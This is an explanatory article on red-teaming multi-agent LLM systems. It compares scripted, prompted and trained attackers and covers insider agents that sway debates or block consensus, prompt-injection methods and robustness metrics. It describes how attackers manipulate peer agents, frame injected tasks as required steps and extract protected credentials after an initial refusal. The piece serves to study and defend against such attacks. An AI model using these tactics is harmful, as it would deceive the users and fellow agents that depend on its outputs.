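# Scripted and model-driven attackers in red-teaming multi-agent LLM systems: how attacker strength changes measured robustness

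## Multi-agent systems, their attackers and what a robustness score records

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of model-based agents that exchange messages and produce a joint result, such as an answer, a decision or a payment. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, sets the minimum at two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The agents may all run on the same underlying model. One agent's output becomes another's input, so when an attacker gets one agent to accept a false claim, the claim reaches the others as a fellow agent's opinion.

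Red-teaming means attacking a system under test conditions and counting the attacks that succeed. A scripted attacker follows text or a decision rule that the tester fixed before the test. A model-driven attacker uses a language model to write its messages during the test. Measured robustness describes how well the system did against the attackers in that test, so a different attacker could have produced a different figure for the same system.

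### One debate, from question to score

In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), four agents debate a multiple-choice question from MMLU-Pro, a standard exam-style question set. Three are benign and run on Qwen3.5-9B. The fourth is an insider, a malicious agent that takes part as an ordinary member, and runs on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

In an example question, the correct option is C, and before the run the experimenters assign a wrong option, F, as the attacker's target. Each agent first answers alone. In the next round, every agent sees the other three agents' answers and arguments, is told to re-examine its own reasoning, and answers again. The insider answers F every time and changes only its argument. After three rounds, the experimenters take a majority vote of the benign agents' final answers. If those answers are F, F and C, the system fails on this question because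 the majority is wrong, and accuracy for the run is one third because one of the three benign agents is correct. Ju and colleagues ran 400 questions with three random seeds, or 1,200 debates for each attacker, and averaged the results. With no attack, the benign agents got 68.9% of their answers right, which is the baseline for measuring damage.

This design does not count the insider's own vote. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), an early study of debates with one hostile member, calculates the effect of counting it. If each of three agents is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If one agent is replaced with a member that is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which has probability p². At p = 0.7, accuracy falls from 78% to 49%. That 29-point drop involves no persuasion, and a script that always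 prints a wrong answer would cause it. When the insider's vote is not counted, the insider can lower accuracy only by persuading the other agents, so the test distinguishes weak persuaders from strong ones much better.

### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker. The attacker can be an insider who belongs to the group, or a user working through the ordinary interface. The attacker can also control outside material that the agents read, or shared infrastructure such as the coordinator that assigns tasks or the router that carries messages. An attacker who intercepts messages between agents fits best in this last category.

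An attacker's position alone can determine the result. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates among five agents in which a separate model, the orchestrator, assigns the task and composes the final answer. When three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer, the final answer became wrong on 28.3% of the tasks that the system otherwise got right. When the attacker controlled the orchestrator, the figure was 100%, because the orchestrator ignored the debate and returned the wrong answer.

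In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, a tool result or another agent's message. In Liu and colleagues' design, an instruction in the task text reaches all five agents at once, whereas a poisoned document that only one agent retrieves reaches the others only if that agent includes the content in its reply. The right defense also depends on whether the user is malicious. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PIPETTE*, an agent can stay safe by refusing a malicious user outright. An agent with an innocent user and a poisoned document has a harder job, because it must ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the document to finish the work.

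A full threat model therefore includes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and position. The insider described by Ju and colleagues knows the number of agents, which agents communicate with each other and the benign agents' system prompts. It also has transcripts of earlier debates, but no access to the other agents' weights or internal states.

### Fixed text, fixed rules and frozen replay

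Papers use "scripted" or "static" for at least three things.

One kind of attacker uses fixed text. *AgentDojo* (2024) is a widely used test environment in which a single agent handles email, banking, travel bookings and Slack messages while an attacker tries to hijack it. It includes a template that presents the attacker's goal as an important note the agent should deal with before continuing its task. The tester fills in the goal, and the rest of the wording stays the same for every system.

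Another kind of attacker follows a fixed rule that depends on the current state. Besides the debate, Ju and colleagues ran a consensus game in which agents start at random whole-number positions from 0 to 20 and try to converge on a single position. Their "Extreme" attacker always declares whichever end of the range is farther from the benign agents' current average. If the others stand at 4, 6 and 8, it declares 20; if they move to 12, 13 and 14, it switches to 0. Their "Random" attacker is also rule-based, but it ignores the state and draws a new position each round.

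Frozen replay is a scripted attack that uses text written by a model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other models over several rounds, saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks, and later sent them unchanged to the same targets and to different ones. The attacking models had written each input in response to a particular target's answers. The replayed attack is scripted because its inputs are fixed, but its text may be far better than a tester's template. "Robust to static attacks" can refer to tests with either replayed attacks or templates, and these tests are very different.

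### Prompted, searching and trained attackers

The simplest model-driven attacker is an ordinary model with instructions. The "Prompt-based" insider of Ju and colleagues is Qwen3-4B, instructed in its system prompt to prevent consensus. Any skill it has comes from the base model.

A searching attacker also uses feedback from the target. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one of the methods He and colleagues use, an attacking model writes several candidate injections and the tester runs the target on each. A judge model scores how close each run came to the attacker's goal. The search drops the low-scoring candidates, and the attacking model rewrites the rest. He and colleagues allowed TAP 250 attempts for each pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal. Their genetic search had 248 attempts, in 31 generations of eight candidates.

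A trained attacker learns before the attack. In the reinforcement-learning methods that He and colleagues study, a model writes batches of injections against a practice target, earns a reward for each one that makes the agent carry out the planted task, and learns to write more like those. To limit contact with the real system, Ju and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the benign agents, then trained the insider mostly against that model.

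These kinds of attacker overlap. Ju and colleagues' trained insider still searches during play. It drafts several messages, uses the imitation model to predict the group's reaction to each, and sends the one with the largest predicted effect. The practical difference is that training takes a lot of work once, up front, while search has to be repeated for every case.

### Two properties that the word "adaptive" blurs

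An attacker is adaptive if it changes its next attempt in response to what the target did. A language model is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Jain and colleagues ran a control in which the attacking model wrote fresh text for each of 15 attempts but had no record of its earlier attempts or the target's answers, so it was model-driven but not adaptive. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method discussed in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), is adaptive but not model-driven. An optimizer adjusts a string of characters step by step according to how a model responds, for 500 steps in the case the paper examines. No attacker model composes the string, which often reads as gibberish. The Extreme rule is also adaptive in a limited sense, though anyone could write out all its moves in advance.

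A second source of confusion is the word "adaptive", which He and colleagues say two research communities use differently. Machine-learning papers have used it for an attacker that knows which defense is in place and designs against it, while security researchers use it for an attacker that refines its attack through repeated contact with the target. He and colleagues call the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". Below, "defense-aware" describes an attacker that knows the defense, and "adaptive" describes one that revises its attack across attempts.

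An attacker can be adaptive without being defense-aware, or defense-aware without being adaptive. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives its attacker no information about defenses, but after every attempt the attacker learns whether it worked and reads the transcript. Someone who studies a filter's rules and writes a single message to get past it, with no second try, is defense-aware but not adaptive. Ju and colleagues list the absence of adaptive attacks among their limitations, meaning that they never retrained the insider against any of the defenses. Their insider does respond to the discussion in every round, so a reader who takes "adaptive" in its security sense would imagine a much less responsive attacker than the one they ran.

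### What the tester counts

Four measures carry most of the literature. *AgentDojo* and He and colleagues speak of "utility" where the table has task success.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Task success without attack | Share of ordinary tasks that the system completes with no attacker present |
| Task success under attack | Share of attacked cases in which the system still completes the user's task |
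| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches its goal |
| ASR@k | Share of cases in which at least one of k attempts reaches the goal |

Definitions vary slightly between papers. *AgentDojo* counts an attacked run as a success only if the agent finishes the user's task and avoids harmful side effects, while He and colleagues count any attacked run that finishes the task.

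ASR and task success need not add up to 100%, because an agent can complete neither the attacker's task nor the user's. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defense on *AgentDojo* tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero in the reported trials with its default prompt. In the logs, it often put off financial actions it considered underspecified. An ASR of zero is poor evidence of resistance if the agent makes no payments at all, so the experimenters added a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act.

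Agents in a debate get some answers wrong even without an attack. Liu and colleagues therefore run every task twice, once clean and once attacked, with the same settings and random seed, and compute ASR only over the tasks that the clean run got right. If the clean run solves 60 of 100 questions and the attacked run gets 12 of those wrong, ASR is 12/60, or 20%. This is fairer to the system than counting every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. However, agents that sample their answers may still change a few from right to wrong without an attack, and only a second clean run would show how many.

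The number of attempts, k, can outweigh every other factor in a score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which one jailbreak method (a way of getting a model to comply with a forbidden request) scored 0.89 with 392 sampled responses per request, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 0.31 with one. At a 1% chance of success per sample, 392 samples produce at least one success on 98% of requests. Repeated attempts can also raise the score of scripted attacks. *AgentDojo* sometimes runs several fixed attacks on each case and counts a success if any of them works, to approximate an attacker who picks the best one each time.

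### Who decides that an attack worked

A multiple-choice debate can be scored against the answer key. When agents take actions, a program can check the results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how *AgentDojo* uses fixed functions to check the simulated environment after a run, for instance to see whether an email was sent or money was moved. Programmatic checks can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues found that their output checks could miss a protected value that a model leaked in the middle of a refusal.

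When success is defined more vaguely, for example as a harmful reply, testers usually have a judge model decide whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the real successes, and about one in six of the responses it flagged was a false alarm. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the successes. The same responses would therefore give very different ASRs depending on the judge.

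Judge error also biases comparisons between attackers, because false alarms accumulate with attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100 independent attempts that all fail. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack that relies on drawing many samples, had the highest ASR of the methods before a correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it. When a model judges the results, the ASR of an adaptive attacker with hundreds of attempts may be inflated in the same way. Checking a sample of its successes by program or by hand takes little effort and helps catch such errors.

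### Why testers use scripts at all

Researchers use scripted attacks mostly because they need very little compute. In He and colleagues' set-up, a static attack runs the target once per case, while their searches run it roughly 250 times and also have to run an attacking model and a judge. A script also can't refuse, whereas Jain and colleagues note that an attacking model's refusals limit what it can discover.

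Scripts are also repeatable. Another laboratory can send the same text next year, whereas a hosted attacking model may have changed without notice by then. Every system in a comparison also faces the same input, so nobody can blame a poor result on having faced a harder attack by chance.

The script's advantage of treating every target equally is weaker than it looks, because a model-driven attacker can also provide a kind of equal treatment. Damianakis and Psounis use one fixed open model against every target, with the same budget for each, so the effort is the same even though the texts differ. A script's identical words may happen to suit one system's weaknesses and miss another's. Damianakis and Psounis call the benchmark's own templates the "zero-adaptivity floor" of attacker strength, which fairly describes what a test with fixed text measures.

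## Theory: why the score depends on the attacker

A test with fixed text shows how a system did against one attacker. Security researchers usually want robustness to mean more than that: how well the system does against the worst attacker the threat model allows. Let A be the set of all attackers that fit the threat model. Let P(a) be the system's performance against attacker a, for instance the share of cases that a fails to break. Then:

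robustness = the minimum of P(a) over every attacker a in A

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, gives a common worst-case definition. Under this definition, robustness is measured by the average loss over all inputs when each input has undergone the most damaging change that the threat model permits. The paper also explains why this is hard to measure. A few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but measuring the lowest performance requires finding the most damaging attacker. When agents read free text, testers cannot search through everything an attacker might write.

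### What one tested attacker can bound

Suppose a script breaks 12 of 100 cases, so P is 88%. Because the script belongs to A, the minimum over A is at most 88% and could be far lower. Any tested attacker therefore sets only an upper bound on robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack shows that a defense can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing a language-model defense can show, at best, that a serious attempt to break it failed.

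A lower bound needs a proof that performance never falls below a given level. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues found that such proofs were mostly limited to networks designed for the purpose, and that each proof covered only a specific set of examples.

The upper bound also requires the tested attacker to belong to A. If a tester gives the attacker a password that no real attacker would have, the result is not a bound under the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues treat such results as useful research but not as a break of the defense.

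They are much less lenient about secrecy. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, they assume the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A hidden system prompt would fail the second condition if a clever query could get an agent to repeat it.

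### Combining attackers case by case

Now suppose a model-driven attacker breaks 20 of the same 100 cases, including 5 that the script also breaks.

| | Model-driven attacker succeeds | Model-driven attacker fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Script succeeds** | 5 | 7 |
| **Script fails** | 15 | 73 |

Between them, the two attackers break 12 + 20 − 5 = 27 cases, so the upper bound on robustness falls to 73%. A third attacker could raise the number of broken cases but not lower it. The totals alone don't determine that number, since 12 and 20 successes are compatible with anything from 20 to 32 broken cases. Testers therefore have to keep the result of every attacker on every case. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to take the worst result for each case and then average over cases.

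Averaging over attackers can make a system look more robust than it is. The two attackers have a mean ASR of 16%, which suggests a robustness of 84%, although one of them has already brought the system down to 80%. Adding a third attacker that never succeeds lowers the mean ASR to 10.7% and raises the apparent robustness to 89%, even though the system hasn't changed.

The union describes an attacker who tries both methods on every case, so the threat model has to allow two attempts per case. An attacker who gets only one attempt and can't tell in advance which method will work would break fewer than 27 cases. Chance also enlarges the union. If two identical attackers each have an independent 20% chance of breaking each case, together they break 36% on average, even though they have the same abilities. A fair comparison gives the best single attacker as many attempts as the whole group.

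Results from Jain and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. They had three models attack each of three target models in 21 scenarios, with five battles per pairing in each scenario. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the target, by their counts, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in 9 scenarios, Gemini itself in 8 and GPT-5.4 in 2. At least one of the three succeeded in 12 scenarios. When Opus was the target, Opus itself succeeded in 7 scenarios, and the other two attackers succeeded in no additional ones.

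Jain and colleagues report a larger headline figure, with the pooled attackers finding 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. However, the pool had three times as many battles, and no two successes used the same input, so the pooled count is the total number of successes. The number of broken scenarios is more informative for a bound on robustness.

### Repeated attempts when cases differ

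If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A system that stops 99% of single attempts would therefore still fail in about 14% of cases (1 − 0.99^15) against an attacker with 15 attempts.

That calculation is right for a single case, or for cases that are all equally hard. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive it for one task and then show why the average over a whole benchmark behaves differently. If ten of 100 cases have a 10% chance of breaking per attempt and the other 90 never break, the average chance is again 1%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has broken 79% of the ten vulnerable cases, or 7.9% of the total, while the formula gives 14%. After 392 attempts, the ASR is still only 10%, while the formula gives 98%. Putting the average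 rate into the formula overstates ASR@k whenever cases differ in difficulty, because further attempts on an easy case achieve nothing once it has been broken.

When the success curve flattens, the remaining cases aren't necessarily safe. Some may have a very small chance of falling on each attempt and fall much later. Schaeffer and colleagues examined jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that the model resisted all k attempts fell exponentially with k. For most of the models, though, the share of requests still unbroken followed a power law, falling roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. With b = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share. The decline is slow because a few requests are very hard to break. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, so no very hard requests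 remained.

Researchers disagree about how far such a curve can be extended. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law under weak attacks and an exponential one under strong attacks, and supports this theory with tests on four commercial models. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no clean power law because the exponent drifts as attempts increase. He also argues that the limited number of prompts in the test sets could explain the reported switch to exponential growth. His own model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, predicted results at 10,000, but he tested it only on open LLMs with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

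A tester who ran 15 attempts should therefore report ASR@15 and treat any figure for 1,500 attempts as a guess about the hardest cases. All these calculations also assume that attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so its chance of success can change between attempts. Biroli excludes such iterative attacks from his model.

### What zero successes can mean

In Jain and colleagues' control without attack history, the attacker succeeded in 0 of 36 battles. If the true attack success rate (ASR) were p, the chance of seeing no success in 36 independent battles would be (1 − p)^36. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 8%, so the result still allows an ASR of up to about 8%, the one-sided 95% limit. Jain and colleagues use the two-sided Wilson interval, which gives an upper limit of 9.64%. Lowering the one-sided limit to 1% would take 299 battles without a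 success.

Even 8% may be optimistic, because the 36 battles came from only three scenarios, each repeated with two attacking models and two targets.

The confidence limit accounts only for chance variation in this attacker's results. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles (36%) in the same scenarios. More battles with the weaker attacker would have narrowed the interval around its win rate but provided little information about the stronger attacker's.

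A score of zero can also result from a success check that misses successful attacks. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a compliance assistant must protect confidential details about a vendor. The main check found no successful attacks in 45 battles, while a broader scan of the output found protected markers in 24. Some of the additional detections in the study merely repeated text the attacker had supplied, so 24 probably overstates the number of leaks. Jain and colleagues do not treat any zero from the main check as proof of security.

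### How scripts make a system look too safe

The attack text may be out of date. Nasr and colleagues criticize the common practice of reusing published collections of attack prompts, which worked on some earlier model when they were released. Developers can read the same collections, so a low ASR may show only that a newer model resists a few well-known tricks.

Defenses that train a model on known attacks, or tune a protective prompt against them, may also overfit to the test. Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for training and testing probably overstates robustness, even if that attack was the strongest available beforehand. Holding out some attack texts for testing helps little if they share a template with the training texts, since a model that has learned to recognize the template will recognize them too.

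A fixed collection of attacks also leaves out techniques. Prompt Sandwiching, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the agent doesn't forget it. This helps against planted text that tries to distract the agent. But their search found injections that presented the attacker's task as a required step towards the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't expose this deception, and testing with a script that lacked the technique would not have revealed the weakness.

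Finally, fixed text can't respond to a refusal. In one battle that Jain and colleagues describe, Opus refused a direct request for a credential but later included the password while explaining how to encode a connection string. Nearly all the successes in their main experiment came after the first round. The same weakness would appear in a debate if a benign agent pointed out an arithmetic error in the insider's argument. A scripted insider would repeat the error in the next round, whereas a model-driven one could concede the point and try another argument.

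### How tests make a system look too weak

Tests with either scripted or model-driven attackers can also understate robustness, because the tester often knows more than a real attacker would. A script might name the exact tool and account number that an agent should use, while a stranger planting text on a public web page would have to guess both. In some of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker's input contains the protected value, so a successful attack may show only that the agent repeats forbidden text, which is a weaker finding than a leak.

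Success checks can be too lenient. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* compares a judge model with a search for refusal phrases in replies, and reports a higher attack success rate (ASR) with the phrase search. The search can count a confused or useless answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

Checks on actions have similar problems. In Jain and colleagues' code-review scenario, the attacker wins if the agent approves the submission, even if the attacker has already repaired the vulnerable code. When they excluded approvals that seemed to involve repairs, successes in one set of 540 battles fell from 180 to 143, though this rough filter may also remove real failures. In the support-ticket scenario, which had the most successes of the 21 scenarios, the attacker wins if a forbidden referral code appears in any draft reply, even if the reply is to the attacker's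 own ticket and no other customer sees the code.

A test may also remove memory the defender would normally have. If every attempt starts a fresh session, an agent can't detect that the same person keeps rephrasing the same request. Restoring the memory cut ASR from 57% to 31% in one of Jain and colleagues' comparisons. The fresh-session figure is the right one if the deployed agent also starts afresh each time.

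### When the model-driven attacker is the weaker one

Under the definition of robustness, a stronger attacker is one that does more damage to a particular system, whatever produces its messages. In the consensus game run by Ju and colleagues, the fixed Extreme rule did more harm than a prompted Qwen3-4B. A small model may argue badly, drift from its goal or reveal that it is the attacker. A more capable model may refuse to write the attack, and many refusals in a run can make the target look robust.

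A model-driven attacker is certain to match a script only if it can send the script's text and does so when nothing else works better. In the 100-case example, only the script succeeded in 7 cases. The model-driven attacker could have written the same words, so it missed those cases because it searched poorly. Scripts cost little to run, so testers have good reason to keep them in the union after adding a stronger attacker.

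Researchers who attack image classifiers use similar comparisons to detect a faulty test. In their field, an adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The usual attack computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error, and takes many small steps in that direction. According to Athalye and colleagues, a one-step attack should never beat a many-step attack, and random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that the many-step attack misses. If either happens, the many-step attack has probably got stuck, and the tester should fix it before crediting the defense.

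Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Images that fooled the defended models still existed, but the standard attack couldn't find them. When a defense included a step with no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. With this and related methods, they defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

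By 2020, defense-aware attacks had become the accepted standard for testing, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defenses whose developers had tried to meet that standard. No single method worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that automation can't replace tailoring an attack to each defense.

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defenses have fallen below the standard of a decade ago. They also note that algorithms that need little compute break image defenses better than people do, whereas automated attacks on text are slow and skilled people often beat them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for example, needs 256,000 queries to optimize a 20-token string. A single automated attacker is therefore likely to give a looser bound on robustness for a group of agents than for an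 image classifier.

### Byzantine faults and persuasion

Distributed computing researchers have worked with a worst-case attacker since the early 1980s. This attacker, called a Byzantine agent, is a member of the group that may behave in any way. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, count bad answers, biased scores, silence, collusion and sending different values to different members as Byzantine behavior. A classical fault-tolerance proof covers every such behavior as long as the number of Byzantine members stays below a limit, so it gives a lower bound on robustness, which red-teaming can't.

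In Jo and Park's system, worker agents answer a question separately and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors. With a single score per evaluator, this is the ordinary median. Suppose five honest evaluators give a good answer 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 out of 20, and two Byzantine evaluators give it 0. The mean drops from 15 to 10.7, but the median drops only to 14, which is still within the range of honest scores. As long as most evaluators are honest, a few false scores can't move the result very far.

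Suppose a malicious worker writes a wrong answer so convincing that the five honest evaluators give it 16, 17, 17, 18 and 18. The median will be high whatever the other two do, so the system will choose a wrong answer even though the aggregation worked correctly. The protection covers how the system combines honest scores, not how honest evaluators arrive at them. Jo and Park assume that honest agents won't produce answers far outside a known probability distribution, but a persuasive attacker tries to make them do so. Their tests don't examine this weakness because their simulated attackers insert advertisements, alter numbers or hand out full and zero scores by a fixed rule.

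An attacker can also exceed the limit on faulty agents through persuasion. If a proof allows for one Byzantine agent among four and that agent persuades another, two agents now push the wrong answer, although only one broke the rules.

Filtering messages by their content doesn't fully solve the problem. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes a method in which each agent scores its neighbors' responses, discards the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own answer using the rest. The paper distinguishes adversarial agents, which may ignore the protocol, from faulty ones, which follow it but make mistakes that later rounds may correct. An insider with a plausible argument is harder to filter out, because the model that scores the argument is the same one the insider is trying to convince, and it can keep a fluent false argument over a clumsy correct one. Ju and colleagues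 tried this filter and two others against their trained insider in debate, and each removed only part of the damage.

The classical guarantees also concern deterministic algorithms, whose response to a given message is fixed. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) calls it unclear how these guarantees carry over to agents that sample their answers from a prompted model, and in its experiments a single Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus collapse. Some of the older tools still help, such as reliable broadcast, which stops a member from telling different agents different things. A comparable guarantee for a debate would need a proven limit on how far one message can move an honest agent's answer. Without one, testers can only measure how far particular insiders move it.

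## Experiments inside groups of agents: rule-based, prompted and trained insiders

The most direct comparison of insiders comes from the consensus game that Ju and colleagues ran alongside their debates. They tested six insiders, ranging from a rule that picks random numbers to a trained model, in the same seat and with the same starting positions. Most other experiments on agent groups test one kind of attacker or change several things at once, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in score to the attacker.

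### Six insiders in one seat

The three benign agents, again running on Qwen3.5-9B, try to converge on one position from 0 to 20. Their prompts make one stubborn, one easily led and one neutral. In each round, every agent sees the others' positions and latest messages, then sends a short message and chooses its next position. The game ends when the three benign agents choose the same position, or after ten rounds. The insider's own position doesn't count, so it has to keep the other three from converging.

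The Random and Extreme insiders choose their positions by rule, but Qwen3-4B writes the message for each position. A fully scripted insider, which also used template messages, might do less harm than these two did.

In the prompted insider, Qwen3-4B chooses both the message and the position. Ju and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of that model on 5,645 responses by malicious agents in recorded games, and built two further insiders with reinforcement learning. One is a small network that learned only which position to declare, while a language model writes a matching message. The other, the full attack, starts from the fine-tuned copy and learned to choose message and position together. It was rewarded when ten rounds passed without agreement, penalized when the benign agents agreed, and given a small extra reward whenever they moved further apart. Both reinforcement-learning insiders were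 trained against a smaller model that imitates the benign agents.

Each insider played 1,000 games, 200 with each of five random seeds. The table gives the share of games in which the benign agents reached consensus, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Insider | What chooses the position | Consensus rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.8% ± 8.9 |
| Random | Fixed rule | 30.4% ± 8.2 |
| Extreme | Fixed rule | 24.4% ± 7.0 |
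| Prompted | Qwen3-4B | 32.4% ± 10.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 32.5% ± 8.8 |
| Position-only learner | Small trained network | 23.2% ± 7.7 |
| Fully trained | Trained Qwen3-4B | 14.0% ± 4.2 |

On average, both rules did at least as much harm as the prompted model. Replacing the Extreme rule with a prompted insider would have made the test easier, raising consensus by 8 points.

That 8-point difference is uncertain, though. If all games were independent, the rates in batches of 200 would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The actual standard deviation was 11 points for the prompted insider and 7 for the Extreme rule. Something about each seed must have affected many of its games at once, so the 1,000 games provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones would. The fully trained insider's lead over the Extreme rule is more certain, because the gap is larger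 and the trained insider's results varied less.

The network that learned only which position to take did barely more damage than the Extreme rule, which also controls only the position and can be stated in one sentence. Damage increased more when the insider also learned what to say. The two learned insiders used different training methods, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but it suggests that a rule can do most of the harm possible through positions alone and little of the harm possible through language.

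### The same insiders against other models

Ju and colleagues then ran the insiders, without retraining them, against groups built on six other models. The next table shows the consensus rates. For each model, the script column gives the rate under the more harmful of the two rules.

| Model behind the benign agents | No attack | Stronger script | Prompted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 59.0% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
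| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 49.5% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1% | 56.7% | 56.1% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 70.6% | 59.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 75.3% |

Here the prompted insider did at least as much harm as either script on all six models, though on three of them the difference from the stronger script was about a point or less. The scripts' advantage on Qwen3.5-9B therefore does not hold generally.

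How much a script overstates robustness also depends on the model. On Mistral-Small-24B, the better script left consensus 28 points higher than the trained insider did. On Gemma the gap was 3 points, so a tester who used only scripts would have measured robustness to this set of attackers almost correctly. All six figures for the trained insider are upper bounds on robustness, because it learned to disrupt a different model.

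The scripts did better at ranking the models. The stronger script and the trained insider rank the six models in the same order by consensus under attack, except that Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B swap places. The rankings agree less when the models are sorted by how far consensus fell from its attack-free level. Qwen2.5-14B is then the second most damaged model under the script and the fifth under the trained insider.

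Even the strongest insider's effect depends on which agents it can reach. Ju and colleagues placed it in groups of five benign agents with different communication links and allowed 20 rounds. When it could reach everyone, consensus fell from 38% to 18%. When its only link was to a stubborn benign agent at the center of a star-shaped network, consensus rose slightly, from 80% to 88%. A tester could therefore use a trained attacker and still overestimate robustness by placing it in a poorly connected position.

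### How much three filters seem to help

Ju and colleagues tested three defenses that limit what each benign agent reads. After filtering, the agent still chooses its own message and position.

W-MSR comes from a 2013 algorithm for networks that have to agree on a number. Each benign agent ignores the neighbors with the lowest and highest positions, along with their messages, which leaves one neighbor in a group of four. This filter removes an insider at the edge of the range but amplifies the influence of one in the middle. For example, if the benign agents hold positions 4, 7 and 11 and the Extreme rule sends the insider to 20, the agents at 4 and 7 keep only the neighbor at 11, and the agent at 11 keeps only the neighbor at 7. No benign agent reads the insider's message. If the insider declares 8 instead, the agents at 4 and 7 both keep only the insider.

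CP-WBFT filters neighbors by confidence. The test program calculates an agent's confidence from the probability its model gave to the digits of its chosen position, so an agent can't raise the figure just by claiming to be confident. Each benign agent ignores every neighbor less confident than itself, but always keeps at least one.

SAC is the scoring method from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, described earlier. In this version, the benign agents' model rates every response for reliability from 0 to 1. Each agent drops its lowest-rated neighbor if that neighbor's response scored below its own.

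| Insider | No filter | W-MSR | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | – | 71.5% | 25.1% |
| Random | 30.4% | 66.1% | – | 29.7% |
| Extreme | 24.4% | 36.5% | – | 29.9% |
| Prompted | 32.4% | 46.9% | 41.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 32.5% | 48.1% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Position-only learner | 23.2% | 35.0% | – | 22.0% |
| Fully trained | 14.0% | 23.3% | 13.8% | 13.7% |

The dashes mark combinations to which a filter didn't apply. For example, CP-WBFT can't rate an insider whose position comes from a rule, because no model assigned a probability to that position. Ju and colleagues instead repeat the undefended figure in these cells and add a small mark. A reader who misses the mark could conclude that CP-WBFT does nothing against scripts, when it wasn't tested against them.

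W-MSR raises consensus by about 36 points against the Random insider, 9 points against the fully trained insider, and 12 to 16 points against the other four insiders. The random script is the outlier, so testing against it alone makes W-MSR look excellent.

The random insider had lowered consensus by only 15 points, so undoing its damage can't account for all of those 36 points. At least 20 points must come from some other effect of the filter, perhaps because agents converge more easily when each has just one neighbor to follow. A run with W-MSR and four benign agents would have helped to separate the two effects.

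Hiding the attacker isn't enough to produce agreement either. W-MSR should hide the Extreme insider's position and message from nearly everyone, yet the benign agents agreed in only 36.5% of games. Removing the attacker also removes an honest neighbor from each agent's view. In the example above, the agents at 7 and 11 read only each other, and they may keep swapping positions instead of converging.

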